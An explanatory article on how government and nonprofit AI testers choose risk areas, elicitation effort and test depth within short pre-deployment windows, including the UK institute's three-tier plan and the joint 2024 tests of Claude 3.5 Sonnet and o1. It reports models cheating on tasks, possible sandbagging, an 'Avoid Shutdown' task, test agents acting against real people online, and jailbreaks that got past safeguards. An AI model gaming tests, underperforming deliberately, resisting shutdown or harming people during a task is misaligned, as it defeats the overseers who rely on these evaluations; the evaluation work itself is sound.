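# How government AI testers choose risk areas and depth of testing when they have only days before launch

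## What a short government testing window is and what testers must choose

In pre-deployment testing, outside experts examine a new AI model before its developer releases it. Governments use it to find out whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or could act on its own in ways its operators cannot control. The developer largely sets the timetable. It gives the model, or a snapshot (a saved version, often earlier than the one the public gets), to the testers, who must report early enough for the developer to act on their findings. The testing window runs from the testers' first access to the last point when their findings can still affect the launch. Many of the windows on public record lasted about a week.

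### Who tests, and on what terms

Britain's tester is the AI Security Institute (AISI), opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, joined them in 2026. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the NSA was taking a key role in a new federal testing program, though its deputy director did not say which companies take part.

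None of these bodies can demand a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to compel access and relies on developers' goodwill. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) described this as the first time the company had bypassed the institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that later that month the White House asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. The administration then dropped the request, and AISI had its access back after 17 days. In the United States, CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), and President Trump's executive order of June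 2026 also relies on cooperation. According to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), nothing in the order's testing provisions authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The testers therefore inform the launch decision but do not make it. In an early statement of its approach, the AI Safety Institute (2024) wrote that it was "not a regulator", that it did not aim to designate any system as "safe", and that it was not responsible for companies' release decisions. It influences a launch through the findings it gives the developer. When AISI's red team (staff who simulate attacks on a model) finds a way around a model's safeguards, it shares the result and the company tries to fix the problem, according to the team's leader in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A company that receives a worrying result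 can also delay the launch or go ahead anyway.

### From first connection to report

Testers have to do some of the work before the window opens. The AI Security Institute (AISI) writes, reviews and approves its experiments, and drafts the form of its report, before it connects to the model, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It leaves the final prompts and tool settings open because they depend on how each model behaves.

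AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game them. METR, a private nonprofit that tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities, publishes much more about how it tests, and its reports give a good idea of what happens in a testing window.

Testers must first connect to the model, usually through an API, an interface that lets their software send text and receive replies. Small differences between interfaces cause trouble. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, in November 2025, the API lacked a setting for requesting several replies at once, so METR's scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and runs it in a loop) used more text for each action. METR raised the token budget, the cap on how much text the model may read and write, to 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest ever.

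Testers also need a secure place to run the model. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had used their internet access to act against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most testing around the end of September, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

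Testers next do trial runs, in which they try a few tasks, look for faults and adjust the prompts and tools. AISI keeps the tasks it uses for tuning separate from the tasks it scores, since tuning on the scored tasks would make the model look better than it is. Testers then do the full runs. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, each with an estimate of how long it would take a skilled person. METR used the results to calculate a "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. It was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to almost six hours.

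A score like that is provisional until testers read the transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did. METR's staff read many failed runs from an earlier snapshot and identified seven faulty tasks, some of which assumed tools that the agent did not have. Without those seven, the time horizon rose to 3 hours 28 minutes. Successful runs need reading too, because models can cheat. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and it considered neither figure robust. Transcript reading may also be getting less dependable. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs from the institute's own pre-deployment testing that several properties that make AI systems possible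 to monitor are weakening.

Testers spend the end of the window on quality checks and reporting. If a language model graded the answers, they compare its grades with those of human experts. Senior researchers and outside advisers review the findings, and the testers then report to the developer, ideally early enough for it to make changes.

A week of access therefore gives less than a week of testing. AI Security Institute staff estimated that even their lightest, fully automated tests take a few days to run, and one to two weeks once quality checks and reporting are included. The time between access and launch can also overstate how long testers had. OpenAI gave METR access to o1-preview on September 3, 2024, nine days before launch, but METR's evaluation ended after six days, on September 9, according to the METR report quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier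 AI Models*.

A developer may also replace the snapshot partway through testing, and the testers then have to decide which runs to repeat. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on earlier "proxy" models that resemble the final one. That would give testers more time, but nobody has settled how similar the two models must be for the results to apply to the final model.

### How long the windows are

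miclchen compiled the best public list of testing windows using the language model Claude Opus 4.6 and only spot-checked it, so its figures need checking against the original documents. Two windows from private evaluators show the usual range.

METR had a short testing window for GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and a longer one for GPT-5 that August. According to the GPT-4.5 system card (the safety document that a developer publishes with a model), as quoted by miclchen, METR had 7 days with an earlier snapshot. METR also wrote that it received access a week before release. For GPT-5, METR received access four weeks before release and its evaluation took three weeks, according to a line from its report that miclchen lists. The first snapshot arrived on July 10, METR shared preliminary results on August 1, and OpenAI launched the model on August 7. As quoted in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*,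 METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, credited the increased access, along with better methods, for a more meaningful evaluation than METR had managed with past models. Three weeks is still less than the 20 business days that EU guidance treats as appropriate for most such evaluations.

Sources can differ on the length of even a documented testing window. For OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, in April 2025, miclchen quotes 15 days from the system card and "three weeks" from METR's report on the same work.

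The lengths of many testing windows are undisclosed, so the published figures may not be typical. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol lists what OpenAI provided, including a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, but gives no length for the window. The earlier US government agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

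### The kinds of test and what they cost

The easiest test to run is a question set. Testers ask the model questions about subjects such as virology or chemical synthesis, and a second language model grades the answers against a rubric that experts wrote. Multiple-choice questions are easier to grade, but open-ended ones show more of what the model knows. Writing and checking a good set is slow, so testers do it in advance. A team can then cover many subjects in a few days. But answering questions about a laboratory procedure is different from helping a real person through it, and AISI warns against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone.

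Agent tasks give the model a scaffold and a goal that takes many steps. A common format is the "capture the flag" challenge, in which the agent must find text hidden on a target computer. A program can check whether the agent found it, so these tests also fit in the few days AISI allows for automated work. But each attempt can run for a long time and use millions of tokens, and testers can also make mistakes in the scaffold.

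In expert red-teaming, specialists work with the model themselves. They may go through the steps of a particular crime, or start from a broad goal such as making a lot of money and see how far the model gets. AISI estimated that limited red-teaming, together with other manual work, takes one to two weeks, and that full red-teaming takes up to several weeks. Because the work requires so much human effort, testers usually try each scenario only once.

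Safeguard attacks are attempts to get past the refusal training, filters and monitors that should stop a model from giving dangerous help. The time they take varies widely. In its early work, AISI broke some models' safeguards immediately with basic prompts, while more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours. In spring 2026, its red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star. Showing that a safeguard has no serious weaknesses takes far longer than finding one, if it is possible at all.

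AISI also runs human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with a model's help and with ordinary tools such as internet search. These studies come closest to measuring the actual danger, but they can take several weeks, so they rarely suit a short window. They are mainly useful there because testers can use the results of an earlier study to decide what score on a quick test should worry them.

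### Elicitation, and why a failed test is weak evidence

Testers want to know the full extent of a model's abilities, but all of these tests measure only what it did during the test. Elicitation means bringing out those abilities through better prompts, tools, more computing power, further training or the removal of safeguards.

Suppose testers hide a code in a file on a practice server and ask a model to retrieve it. They first use a plain prompt that describes the server, and allow the model one reply. It writes a sensible command with the wrong folder name, and the testers record a failure. They then give the same model a scaffold that lets it run commands, read the error messages and try again. The first command fails as before, but the model lists the folders, corrects the name and reads the code on its fourth try, which shows that the first test underestimated its ability.

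Retries alone make a large difference. A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. That may be enough for an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked.

More effort does not always raise the score. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for its coding models, and estimated a time horizon of under an hour, far below the result from METR's own scaffold. METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for a different kind of work. A team with time to try only Codex would have badly underestimated the model.

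A genuine pass shows that the model can do the task in at least one setup. A failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. The failure may be bad luck, since ten failures in ten attempts are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 26%. The task may be broken, or the token budget too small. The model may have refused to answer, which is one reason developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. It may also have been sandbagging, meaning it deliberately did worse than it could. METR found no evidence of sandbagging in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning, but it called its own evidence weak and relied partly on assurances from OpenAI that it had not independently verified.

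A model's failures are some evidence that it lacks an ability when they persist across several setups and agree with other evidence. METR was confident in its result partly because it matched earlier trends and other benchmarks. A short window mostly limits how many setups testers can try. AISI has said that it has "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a motivated user could.

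### What testers must choose

Testers have to choose which risk areas to cover. AISI prioritizes the risks with the greatest potential for harm, and among those, areas where government has special expertise and others are not already doing the work. Its 2024 list covered chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks, effects on society, autonomous systems and the strength of safeguards. CAISI's agreements focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks. Difficulty also affects the choice. METR covered sabotage of an AI lab by its own models for GPT-5 but left it out of its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, partly because a convincing assessment might have needed much deeper collaboration with OpenAI.

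They also have to choose between a prebuilt suite, a set of tests ready to run on the first day, and bespoke elicitation, which they design for the particular model once they have it. The prebuilt suite saves time and lets testers compare the new model with older ones on the same tests, but it can miss whatever is new about the model. Bespoke elicitation can find that, but it may not be finished in time. In early 2026 Apollo Research, a private evaluator, received snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before launch. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and it declined to give any formal assessment, according to the system card that miclchen quotes.

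Testers must also choose between breadth and depth, which depends mostly on how much staff time they have. Suppose four testers have five working days, or twenty person-days in total. If connecting to the model, quality checks and the report take eight, twelve remain for testing. Split across four risk areas, that is three person-days each, enough to run a prebuilt suite and read a sample of the transcripts. Spending all twelve on one area would allow custom prompts, a better scaffold and some expert red-teaming, but would leave the other three areas untested. There is a case for breadth even within one area, because AISI has found that a model's performance can vary greatly between kinds of cyber task, so a low score on one kind of task is weak evidence of how it would do on others.

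AISI's three-tier plan from 2024 was to run quick tests widely and follow up alarming or surprising results with slower ones. The plan fails if a quick test gives a false negative, because testers then have no prompt to look harder. AISI listed the frequency of false negatives as an open scientific question.

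## The UK institute's three-tier plan of 2024

On October 24, 2024, the AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) published its three-tier plan for testing under tight deadlines. Its February 2024 statement already contained the basic idea. The statement described automated question sets as "broad but shallow" tools, and said red-teamers would use the results to decide where to look. The October plan added time estimates and a condition for moving up to each higher tier.

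| Tier | What testers do | When they do it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, light | Run automated tests across many areas | At the start, to find possible concerns quickly | A few days to run; 1–2 weeks with quality checks and a report |
| 2, standard | Design elicitation for the particular model, develop new attacks, study individual successes and failures, do some expert red-teaming | When Tier 1 suggests a relevant gain over the best earlier models in an area of concern | 1–2 weeks |
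| 3, elevated | Do full expert red-teaming and sometimes human uplift studies | When a model has made a significant jump, or Tier 2 gives a concerning result | Several weeks |

AISI wrote that Tier 1 tests have low accuracy and give little confidence that testers have seen the best a model can do. It reserved "meaningful conclusions" for Tier 2, where testers tailor their elicitation to one model by hand. AISI aimed to match this effort to the threat, doing more specialized work when it was worried about a motivated and well-funded attacker.

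Tier 2 also depends on the developer's help. AISI asked for a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not had the usual training to refuse harmful requests. It also asked to be able to switch off other safeguards and train the model further, and it wanted regular technical discussions with the staff who knew the model best. Without that help, testers would spend much of Tier 2 getting around refusals.

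### What triggers a deeper test

A comparison with earlier models triggers Tier 2, so AISI periodically runs its suites on public systems to get scores for them. In an early example, AISI found that language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. A new model that scored 85% on the same questions would be well above those earlier models.

A danger that grows slowly might not set off this trigger. If each new model scores three points higher than the last, ten releases add thirty points, and perhaps none of them counts as a jump. AISI was also working on fixed thresholds. It wanted to name the abilities that would signal severe risk and define in advance which test results would put a model over a threshold. It also favored tests that give partial credit for unfinished work, so testers can see how close a model is to a threshold. In October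 2024, these were still goals.

The comparison also fails if testers examined the older model more carefully. If they spent weeks tuning prompts for last year's model and have three days for this year's, they could record no gain even when there was a large one. AISI described how much bespoke elicitation to do for each model under time pressure as "a key question", but did not answer it.

### How the tiers fit a short window

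If testers did the tiers one after another, they would probably need a month or more. Few developers give them that long. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of the nonprofit's assessment of AI companies, describes a developer whose outside testers included AISI and CAISI. The longest continuous access that developer gave any outside evaluator before launch was between two and three weeks, which is enough for Tier 1 and most or all of Tier 2. METR had a week for GPT-4.5, which is enough for Tier 1 only if the quality checks and the report go quickly.

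Tier 3 is therefore hard to reach before a launch unless testers start on an earlier version of the model. AISI also tests released models, so testers could finish the work after release, but by then the developer can no longer change the launch.

AISI called the approach a "pilot" and described the tiers as a work in progress that represented its "ideal end state". The post includes no example of a model that went through all three tiers, so it is good evidence of how AISI wanted to work in late 2024 but weaker evidence of how it actually worked.

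### How AISI chooses risk areas

Under its rule, AISI gives priority to the risks with the greatest potential for harm, which it used the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a review of the research, to help identify. It also favours areas where government has expertise, such as national security, where a detailed account of how an attack might happen often relies on sensitive information about potential attackers. Finally, it aims to avoid duplicating others' work.

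The AI Safety Institute said in its February statement that its first agenda covered risks that were both significant and plausible, and for which it had the skills in-house or could find a partner that did. Nobody can hire a virologist and write a set of virology tests in a week, so the areas a tester can cover in the days before a launch are mostly the ones it staffed a year earlier. The institute's agenda grew over time, and by October 2024 its societal impacts team had started to look at criminal misuse and at whether AI could help destabilize a society.

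The rule against duplication is in tension with another of AISI's aims. AISI says outside testing is valuable partly because it verifies companies' claims about their own models, and verifying a company's biology results means repeating some of the same tests. The rule makes more sense as advice about whole fields, such as leaving an area to academics who already cover it well, than as a reason to skip whatever the developer has tested.

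The rule also applies to AISI's agenda as a whole. It does not specify what testers should drop when a particular model arrives a week before launch, which the tiers are supposed to determine.

Within each area, AISI tries to build its tests around a risk model, a step-by-step account of how an AI system's abilities could lead to real harm. If the concern is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should resemble what such a person would write, and AISI suggested taking them from recorded conversations between such people and AI systems. Some abilities are too dangerous to test directly, so testers use a safer stand-in task and ask experts whether it is a fair substitute. Because this work takes time, AISI does as much of it as it can before the testing window opens.

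### What AISI fixes before it has the model

AISI calls this advance work "preregistration", a term from medicine and psychology, where researchers record their hypotheses and methods before collecting data so that they can't adjust them later to fit the results. It also saves AISI time, because research directors and outside advisers can criticize the design while there is no deadline, and testers can start running it as soon as they have access.

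The preregistered plan has four parts:

- the background, including the risk model behind each test;
- the method, including the tasks, the baselines, the scoring and the analysis;
- a protocol for elicitation, meaning guidelines for how testers will experiment with prompts, tools and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safeguards);
- the general form of the results, including the headline claims that testers expect to make.

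Most of the risk of under-elicitation comes from the final prompts and settings, which AISI doesn't decide until it has the model. Two teams could follow the same protocol, choose different prompts and get quite different scores.

Building the test suites took thousands of hours, according to *Our First Year*, a November 2024 account by Ilott and Leung, AISI's director and chief technology officer. This preparation let AISI run several testing exercises at once, and it evaluated 16 models in its first year.

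NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls preregistration best practice and defines it in nearly the same words that AISI used in 2024. NAAIMES is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union. To keep tuning separate from scoring, its guidance suggests as a starting point that testers explore with two to five questions, tune on 70–80% of the set and keep 20–30% for the final score.

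With a small question set, this split makes the Tier 2 trigger less reliable. If testers hold back 25 of 100 questions, the score of a model that gets about half of those 25 right has a 95% margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. The test could easily miss a real gain of ten points over the previous model. NAAIMES describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that a very large set does not need to devote so large a share to tuning. Testers who want a sensitive light test therefore need many questions, written well before the model arrives.

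### Testing an earlier version

The other way to gain time is to start testing on an earlier "proxy" model, an option the AI Security Institute was considering. A team that got a proxy six weeks before launch could in principle complete all three tiers, then use the last week to check that its findings still held on the final model.

AISI had not settled how to structure such tests or validate their results, and similarity is hard to judge. Developers often keep training a model until shortly before release, so two versions can score nearly the same on general benchmarks and still differ on the task that matters. In the same post, AISI listed changes to a released system that would justify testing it again: new tools such as web search, extra training for a particular field, and a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Any of these changes could just as easily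 make a proxy differ from the final model.

A dangerous result from the proxy probably applies to the final model more reliably than a reassuring one. If the proxy can plan a cyberattack, the final model most likely can too, unless the developer has deliberately removed the ability. But a few more weeks of training may also give the final model an ability the proxy lacked. Testers could run the same light tests on both versions and repeat the deep tests wherever the scores diverge, but they would again be relying on light tests to decide where to test deeply.

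### When the light test misses a danger

AISI did not know how well a result from one tier could substitute for a result from a higher one. It noted that a light test could produce false positives as well as false negatives, because its bar might be below the concerning level and a model could pass it without being dangerous. A false positive wastes testers' time, but a false negative is worse for safety.

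An invented example shows how much depends on the light test catching real dangers. Testers have ten days and three risk areas. They put the chance that the model is dangerous at 30% in area A and 10% in each of B and C. A light test takes two days and a deep test takes four. Deep tests catch 90% of real dangers, neither kind of test gives false alarms, and only a deep test can confirm a danger.

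Under a tiered plan, the testers spend six days on light tests of all three areas and keep four days for a deep test of an area that the light tests flag. If the light tests catch 60% of real dangers, the chance of a flag is 18% in A and 6% in each of B and C, so the chance of at least one flag is 1 − (0.82 × 0.94 × 0.94), or about 28%. The deep test confirms a flagged danger nine times in ten, so the plan confirms 0.25 dangers on average. If the light tests catch 95%, the average rises to 0.37.

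The testers could instead skip the light tests and spend eight days on deep tests of A and B. They would then confirm an average of 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.36 dangers. The tiered plan confirms far fewer with the weaker light test and only slightly more with the stronger one. The two plans confirm the same number on average when the light tests catch about 91% of real dangers.

In this example, a full round of triage is worthwhile only if the light test is very sensitive. Even a perfect light test would raise the average number of confirmed dangers only to 0.39, because six days of light testing leave time for only one deep test. The light test can be less sensitive when testers know less about where to look. If all three areas had the same chance of danger, about 17% each, two blind deep tests would confirm 0.30 dangers on average, and the tiered plan would match that if its light tests caught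 76% of dangers.

Testers can also change what they do after a clean result. The table compares the two plans above with two variations, using the original chances of danger.

| Plan | Dangers confirmed if light tests catch 60% | If they catch 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Three light tests, then a deep test only if one of them flags an area | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| The same, but with a deep test of A if nothing is flagged | 0.34 | 0.38 |
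| Deep tests of A and B, no light tests | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| A light test of C, then deep tests of A and B, with C replacing B if flagged | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The last plan does best in both columns. It uses two days that the blind plan leaves idle, and a miss by the light test makes the outcome no worse, since C would not have had a deep test anyway. A real tester could do the same by committing some deep testing to the most likely danger before the light results are in, and using light tests to check areas that would otherwise go untested.

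### Making the light test more sensitive

One remedy is to make the light test easier. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) argue for starting with tests that need few resources and are simple enough for failure to be informative. If a model clearly fails a simplified version of a task, it is unlikely to manage the real one. The paper, several of whose authors work at the European AI Office, is about tests that regulators require of developers, but the argument applies just as well to a government tester with a few days.

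Their example is a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. The HonestCyberEval test shows the model the specific pieces of code that contain planted flaws. A real attacker would have no such help, so success is only a weak sign of danger, but a model that fails even with this help probably can't do the job without it. If testers see signs of higher risk, they can move up to BountyBench, which is closer to how security experts work and takes more effort to set up, or to CyberGym, which covers more flaws and appears to be the most expensive of the three.

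This still depends on the model making a proper attempt. A model that refuses, runs out of tokens or deliberately underperforms will also fail an easy test, which is presumably why Mougan and colleagues want the failure to be convincing and unambiguous.

Easier light tests also give more false alarms, which use up deep tests. Suppose that the light tests in the invented example catch 95% of real dangers but also flag 30% of safe areas. Even if the testers always give their one deep test to the flagged area most likely to be dangerous, the tiered plan confirms about 0.33 dangers on average, fewer than two blind deep tests would. Easier light tests help most when testers have time to follow up several flags.

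Testers can also check their results with less effort by comparing them with the developer's own. AISI asked companies for their internal test results to calibrate its tests, and NAAIMES advises testers to investigate any substantial gap between their early scores and published ones. If the developer's score is far higher, the outside testers have probably set something up badly. The comparison won't reveal a mistake that both have made.

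Testers can also save computing by stopping a test once its score is precise enough. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, a 2026 post, describes a tool that does this while the test is running. In AISI's trials, it cut between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without affecting the estimated scores. AISI recognized that stopping early is most dangerous when a model rarely succeeds, since a single success may be what testers are looking for, so the tool requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. The trials used public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond (sets of mathematics and science questions), so the savings may be different for long agent tasks. The tool also doesn't correct for poor elicitation. If the prompts or token budget hold a model back, it will give a precise estimate of a score that is too low. In later experiments, AISI found that token budgets alone can have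 a large effect on scores.

### Whether AISI still uses the tiers

AISI has not clearly said whether it still uses the three tiers. No title on its list of blog posts up to late October 2026 indicates that the tiers have changed or ended, and its 2026 posts about priorities and testing costs don't mention them. AISI may still use the tiers internally, since it keeps the details of its methods confidential, or it may have replaced them without announcing it.

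AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes advice from INESIA, the French government's AI evaluation institute, for testers with limited time, computing, access and expertise. INESIA recommends that they first work out what decision the tests will inform and which results would change the next step. They should then start with lightweight tests and go deeper if they find a signal. This is close to AISI's 2024 plan, but it also lets testers leave out any test whose result would change nothing. AISI doesn't say whether it works this way itself.

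The governments involved have not agreed on what to test first. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists what evaluators should prioritize, including in elicitation, among the questions that the network, NAAIMES, had yet to settle. The July guidance supports a "layered" approach and says automated tests can be particularly valuable for screening. But the network left agent tests, red-teaming and human uplift studies outside the scope of the guidance, which therefore gives no rule for when to move from a light test to a deep one. The network also left open whether it is good practice to replace a test that needs a lot of computing with a version that needs less.

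## The joint US–UK tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024

Within two months of publishing its three-tier plan, AISI published accounts of two testing exercises it had run jointly with CAISI, one of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1. These accounts are still the fullest public record of governments testing unreleased models across several risk areas. They use the institutes' earlier names, US AISI and UK AISI.

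Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on October 22, 2024. US AISI and UK AISI published their findings on November 19, in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and a longer technical report. OpenAI released o1 on December 5, and the institutes published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* and a second technical report on December 18. Both developers received the findings before launch. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), published on launch day, mentions the tests but not their results.

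The institutes did not disclose how long either testing window was. They described each one only as a "limited period" of access.

### How the institutes divided the work

The institutes each ran their own tests in the same risk areas and compared methods and findings as they went. They tested Sonnet on biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards. With o1 they left out safeguards, probably because the version they received lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public release.

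CAISI mainly used public benchmarks. For biology, it chose 1,166 questions from five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, a multiple-choice test of practical research skills. For cyber, it used Cybench, which has 40 capture-the-flag challenges from professional competitions. For AI development, it used nine tasks from MLAgentBench, in which an agent tries to improve a machine-learning model.

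AISI relied more on tests it had built or adapted. Its cyber suite had 47 challenges, 32 of them private, which reduces the risk that a model has seen the answers in training. It also had a suite of software, machine-learning and general reasoning tasks, many adapted from METR's.

AISI did not publish its biology findings for either model, but TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives some idea of its method. Testers asked about harmless viruses instead of dangerous ones to avoid entering classified information into the models. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told the magazine that a model able to give detailed advice about harmless viruses could do the same for dangerous ones.

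Neither exercise treated loss of control as a separate area, but AISI's software suite for o1 included a related task called "Avoid Shutdown". The agent had to ensure that a program would write a specified value to a file after the agent had been shut down, even if an adversary tried to stop it. o1 succeeded in 11% of attempts and the new Sonnet in 21%. The task tested whether the models could do this when told to, so the results are not evidence that they would try it unprompted.

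The two institutes tested overlapping areas so that they could check each other's results, though they could have tested in more depth if each had taken two areas. CAISI also attacked Sonnet's safeguards with a jailbreak that AISI had written for the previous Sonnet. Other US agencies helped CAISI test o1. Specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the cyber tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

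### The scores

The institutes compared the new Sonnet with the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, though they did not run every test on every model. When they tested o1, they added the new Sonnet to the comparison.

The table gives the main scores from the US AISI and UK AISI technical reports on Sonnet (2024) and o1 (2024). Figures after "±" are one standard error, where the reports list it. On MLAgentBench, 0% means no improvement on a simple baseline and 100% usually means matching the best human result.

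| Test | New Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (CAISI), average success per attempt | 26.5% ± 6.6 | 25.8% ± 6.5 | 34.5% ± 7.1 | 29.8% ± 6.9 |
| Cybench (CAISI), solved at least once in ten attempts | 32.5% | 35% | 45.0% ± 8.0 | 35.0% ± 7.6 |
| Cyber tasks at "technical non-expert" level (AISI), ten attempts | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Cyber tasks at "apprentice" level (AISI), ten attempts | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
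| MLAgentBench (CAISI) | 57.3% ± 7.3 | 46.2% ± 5.3 | 47.7% ± 4.0 | 48.7% ± 6.9 |
| Software engineering (AISI) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| Machine learning (AISI) | 5% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| General reasoning (AISI) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Two of these figures differ from the summaries in the same reports. The o1 summary lists o1's score on the apprentice tasks as 46%, but the detailed results and the public overview list it as 36%. The Sonnet summary lists the best comparison model's score on MLAgentBench as 48%, but the results table lists it as 46.2%.

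Many of the gaps between models' scores are too small to mean much. The Sonnet exercise had 14 apprentice-level tasks, so the new Sonnet's 36% is five tasks and the old Sonnet's 29% is four. With so few tasks, the standard error is about 13 percentage points. On Cybench, the new Sonnet was one challenge behind the best comparison model.

Scores also changed when the institutes changed their setup. The old Sonnet averaged 46% on MLAgentBench in November and 30% in December, although it was the same released model. Between the exercises, CAISI had raised the limit on messages per attempt from 60 to 100 and doubled the number of attempts. It also averaged eight tasks instead of nine, but leaving out the ninth would have lowered the November score by only about two points. o1's December score was almost the same as the old Sonnet's November score, but 18 points higher than the old Sonnet's December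 score. To judge how much a new model improves on older ones, testers therefore need to rerun the older ones with the same setup, as the institutes did here, which takes up part of the testing window or the weeks before it.

The safeguard results for Sonnet were much clearer. AISI's main jailbreak, which it had tuned on the earlier version of Sonnet, got the new version to comply with 78% of harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, on a single try and 98% with five tries per request. The jailbroken model was still capable, as its accuracy on hard science questions fell only from 60.6% to 60.1%. CAISI scored the helpfulness of Sonnet's answers from 1 to 5. Without an attack, 98% of answers scored 1. Under each of the four attacks CAISI reported in detail, at least half scored 4 or 5.

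### How much the institutes adapted their tests to each model

Almost all the tests already existed, and most of the work specific to each model went into making them run properly. The institutes used a simple scaffold that ran one command at a time until the model finished or ran out of steps.

With Sonnet, staff tried the tests on a development set of tasks, read the results, and fixed faults in the prompts and tools before doing the full runs. They still found a few bugs at the end. AISI corrected its Python tool and told the agent the name of the computer it was meant to attack, which raised the scores.

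o1 took more work. The early version that OpenAI supplied had trouble calling tools and formatting its answers. The institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, but problems remained after the first full run. They went back to the development tasks, made more fixes and ran the whole set again.

The amount of elicitation varied by area:

- **Biology:** CAISI did several trial runs to fix its software tools for the DNA questions. For o1, it also tried repeated answers and rewrote some questions as open-ended ones.
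- **Cyber:** Both institutes fixed errors in the agents. AISI used one agent design and did not specialize it for particular tasks. Its experts also worked through three tasks with Sonnet by hand.
- **Software and AI development:** AISI tuned its agent on development tasks. In the o1 exercise, it based its fixes on trial runs with the new Sonnet and GPT-4o, and apart from correcting serious errors it did not try to raise scores.
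- **Safeguards:** AISI tuned none of its attacks on the new Sonnet, and CAISI used existing attacks with little or no change.

The safeguard tests needed the least tuning because old attacks worked so well. If those attacks had failed, the institutes would have learned much less, since an attack written for one model can fail on a newer model that is no harder to break.

AISI's experts tested Sonnet by hand, giving it hints or editing its work when it got stuck, to find out how much help it needed. In one task, Sonnet had to break into a website by tampering with a cookie, a small file that the site uses to recognize a visitor. It could not write a working attack even after the experts gave it the right strategy and part of the code. In another, it found every device on a network and made a correct plan but could not carry it out, even with help. These failures are better evidence of a real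 limit than ten failed automated attempts, but AISI tested only three tasks this way.

The o1 report has no equivalent results for o1. AISI drew on earlier work with o1-preview, which could warn users when a hacking technique might set off an alarm and advise them on how to avoid setting it off. AISI thought o1 could probably do the same because it did better than o1-preview on the automated tests. This is a small example of how testers can use an earlier model as a proxy when they have no time to repeat a test.

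### Sonnet and the DNA questions

In the Sonnet exercise, a single choice about elicitation changed how the model compared with human experts. CAISI gave Sonnet 600 questions about reading and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. Without tools, it scored well below the experts, who had access to tools. When CAISI let it write and run Python code with standard biology packages, it scored slightly above them.

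A team that ran only the simpler version would have reported that Sonnet was clearly worse than an expert at this work. That would have been a false negative caused by the setup, and an easy mistake to make, because earlier biology tests often gave models no tools.

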